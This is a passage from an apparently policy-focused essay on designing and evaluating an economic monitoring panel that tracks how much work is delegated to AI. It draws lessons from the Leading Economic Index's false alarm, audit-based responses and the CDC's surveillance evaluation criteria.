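The signal lasted about a year and a half. In January 2024 the index fell for the 23rd month in a row (CUInsight, *Leading Economic Index no longer signals U.S. recession*). The Conference Board nevertheless withdrew the recession signal that month, because six of the ten components had contributed positively over the previous six months (*About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index*, 2024). It still expected growth to slow to nearly zero in the middle of 2024. The index was still falling that autumn, by 2.2 percent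 over six months (The Conference Board, *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Fell in October*, 2024). After the index rose in November, The Conference Board again announced that it no longer signalled an impending recession (*LEADING ECONOMIC INDEX NOVEMBER 2024*, 2024).

A persistence rule would not have prevented this false alarm, because it filters out chance errors that soon disappear, and 23 monthly declines can all have the same cause. To explain the declines, the Conference Board cited shorter working hours in manufacturing, weak orders for manufacturers, and a negative yield spread, meaning that long-term interest rates were below short-term ones. High interest rates and weak manufacturing may have pulled the index down while the rest of the economy kept growing. A delegation panel with too many software-heavy sectors could give the same kind of false signal for years.

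An alarm with a PPV of 47 percent is wrong slightly more than half the time, so one false alarm doesn't make the index useless. But the Conference Board had past recessions to learn from when it chose the index's components, and the designers of a delegation panel have no comparable history. They could still copy the Board's attention to breadth by requiring faster growth in more than half of the panel's sectors before sounding an economy-wide alarm.

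### Who acts on an alarm

An alarm is useful only if somebody has the authority and the means to respond. For a delegation panel, the responders would probably be the ministry responsible for the economy and the regulators of the sectors involved. Operators should publish the alarm when they send it to them, because a minister who receives it privately can ignore it without explanation.

The response should depend on how likely the alarm is to be right. If a measure would prevent $100 million of harm in a real acceleration and do nothing otherwise, a 47 percent chance that the acceleration is real justifies spending up to $47 million on it. An extra audit might easily meet that test, while a ban on unreviewed decisions might not. The audit's result can also help decide whether to take stronger measures. The table continues the example, and assumes that the audit is as accurate as the alarm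 and that its errors are independent of the alarm's.

| Evidence | Chance of a real acceleration | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 2% | Continue the quarterly readings |
| Alarm | 47% | Check the panel's data, audit firms outside it, and draft possible rules |
| Alarm, but the audit finds no acceleration | 16% | Publish both results and repeat the audit |
| Alarm, and the audit confirms it | 88% | Decide on costly measures, such as requiring human review or paying to keep trained staff |

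The audit's errors will be independent of the sentinel system's only if it uses different firms and doesn't rely on the same logs. If both use records from one software supplier, a fault in those records could make both results wrong and the 88 percent figure misleading.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires", such as a law that imposes burdensome measures automatically. They point out that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one caused a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, experts dispute what it means to cross them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They would instead use indicators to structure regular assessment, with explicit triggers for reconsidering plans. One example they suggest is the point when AI systems substantially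 automate more than half of AI research.

Abraham and colleagues provide some evidence against automatic rules. They used the same rules to sort months into phases of risk from self-driving vehicles, once with news reports and once with official collision records. The two versions agreed in 15 percent of the months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance. The sparse news data may be more to blame than the automatic rules, and a panel with its own auditors should have better data. Still, a law that based restrictions on the news-based phases would have applied them in largely the wrong months.

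The argument for automatic triggers is that assessment can become an excuse for delay. Delegation may make firms and voters richer at first, so a government will usually find a reason to wait another year. A reasonable compromise is to make the assessment automatic and leave the costly response to judgement. For example, the law could require an independent audit within three months of an alarm and a public decision from the minister within six. The minister could decide to do nothing, but would have to explain why.

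The means to respond must also be in place before the alarm goes off. Sarma and colleagues argue that policies for displaced workers can wait until effects are observed, but that unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work to build. Similarly, a rule that brings back human review will achieve little if no one has kept training reviewers.

### Evaluating the panel and deciding when to close it

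The CDC's 2001 guidelines for evaluating public health surveillance list nine attributes of a system. They make a practical checklist for a delegation panel.

| Attribute | Question for a delegation panel |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | Can a new auditor apply the case definition and the alarm rule without help from the designers? |
| Flexibility | Can operators add a new kind of AI system without breaking the trend? |
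| Data quality | How many logs are complete, and how often do two auditors classify the same decision alike? |
| Acceptability | What share of the selected firms take part, and how many leave? |
| Sensitivity | What share of real accelerations did the alarm catch? |
| Positive predictive value | What share of alarms were right? |
| Representativeness | Does the weighted panel match independent measurements of the economy? |
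| Timeliness | How much time to act remains when an alarm is published? |
| Stability | Has every reading appeared on schedule, and is there money for the next five years? |

The attributes conflict with one another. A lower threshold improves sensitivity and timeliness but produces more false alarms, and a more thorough audit improves data quality but may drive firms away.

Operators could assess simplicity, data quality and acceptability within a year or two. Sensitivity and predictive value would take much longer to assess. If an acceleration has a 10 percent chance of occurring each year, one country would need about a century to observe ten of them. In the meantime, operators could add artificial accelerations of different sizes to real panel data and record how soon the alarm sounds. This would test the alarm rule, but not whether the panel's sectors move before the economy does.

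The CDC also asks whether a system is useful, meaning whether anyone has used its data to make a decision or take action. A panel can do well on all nine attributes and still fail this test. If no regulator reads its quarterly reports, they waste the firms' time and public money, even if they are accurate.

Before the panel opens, while nobody's job depends on it, designers should therefore write down the conditions for closing it. They could close it if its forecasts score no better than a simple trend at three successive benchmarks, if no government body has used its readings in five years, or if a cheaper source, such as a few well-tested questions in the Census Bureau's business survey, gives the same information. High delegation would not be a reason to close the panel, because people would still need to know whether they could reverse that delegation. If another source replaces the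 panel, the two should overlap for a year, as when a case definition changes.
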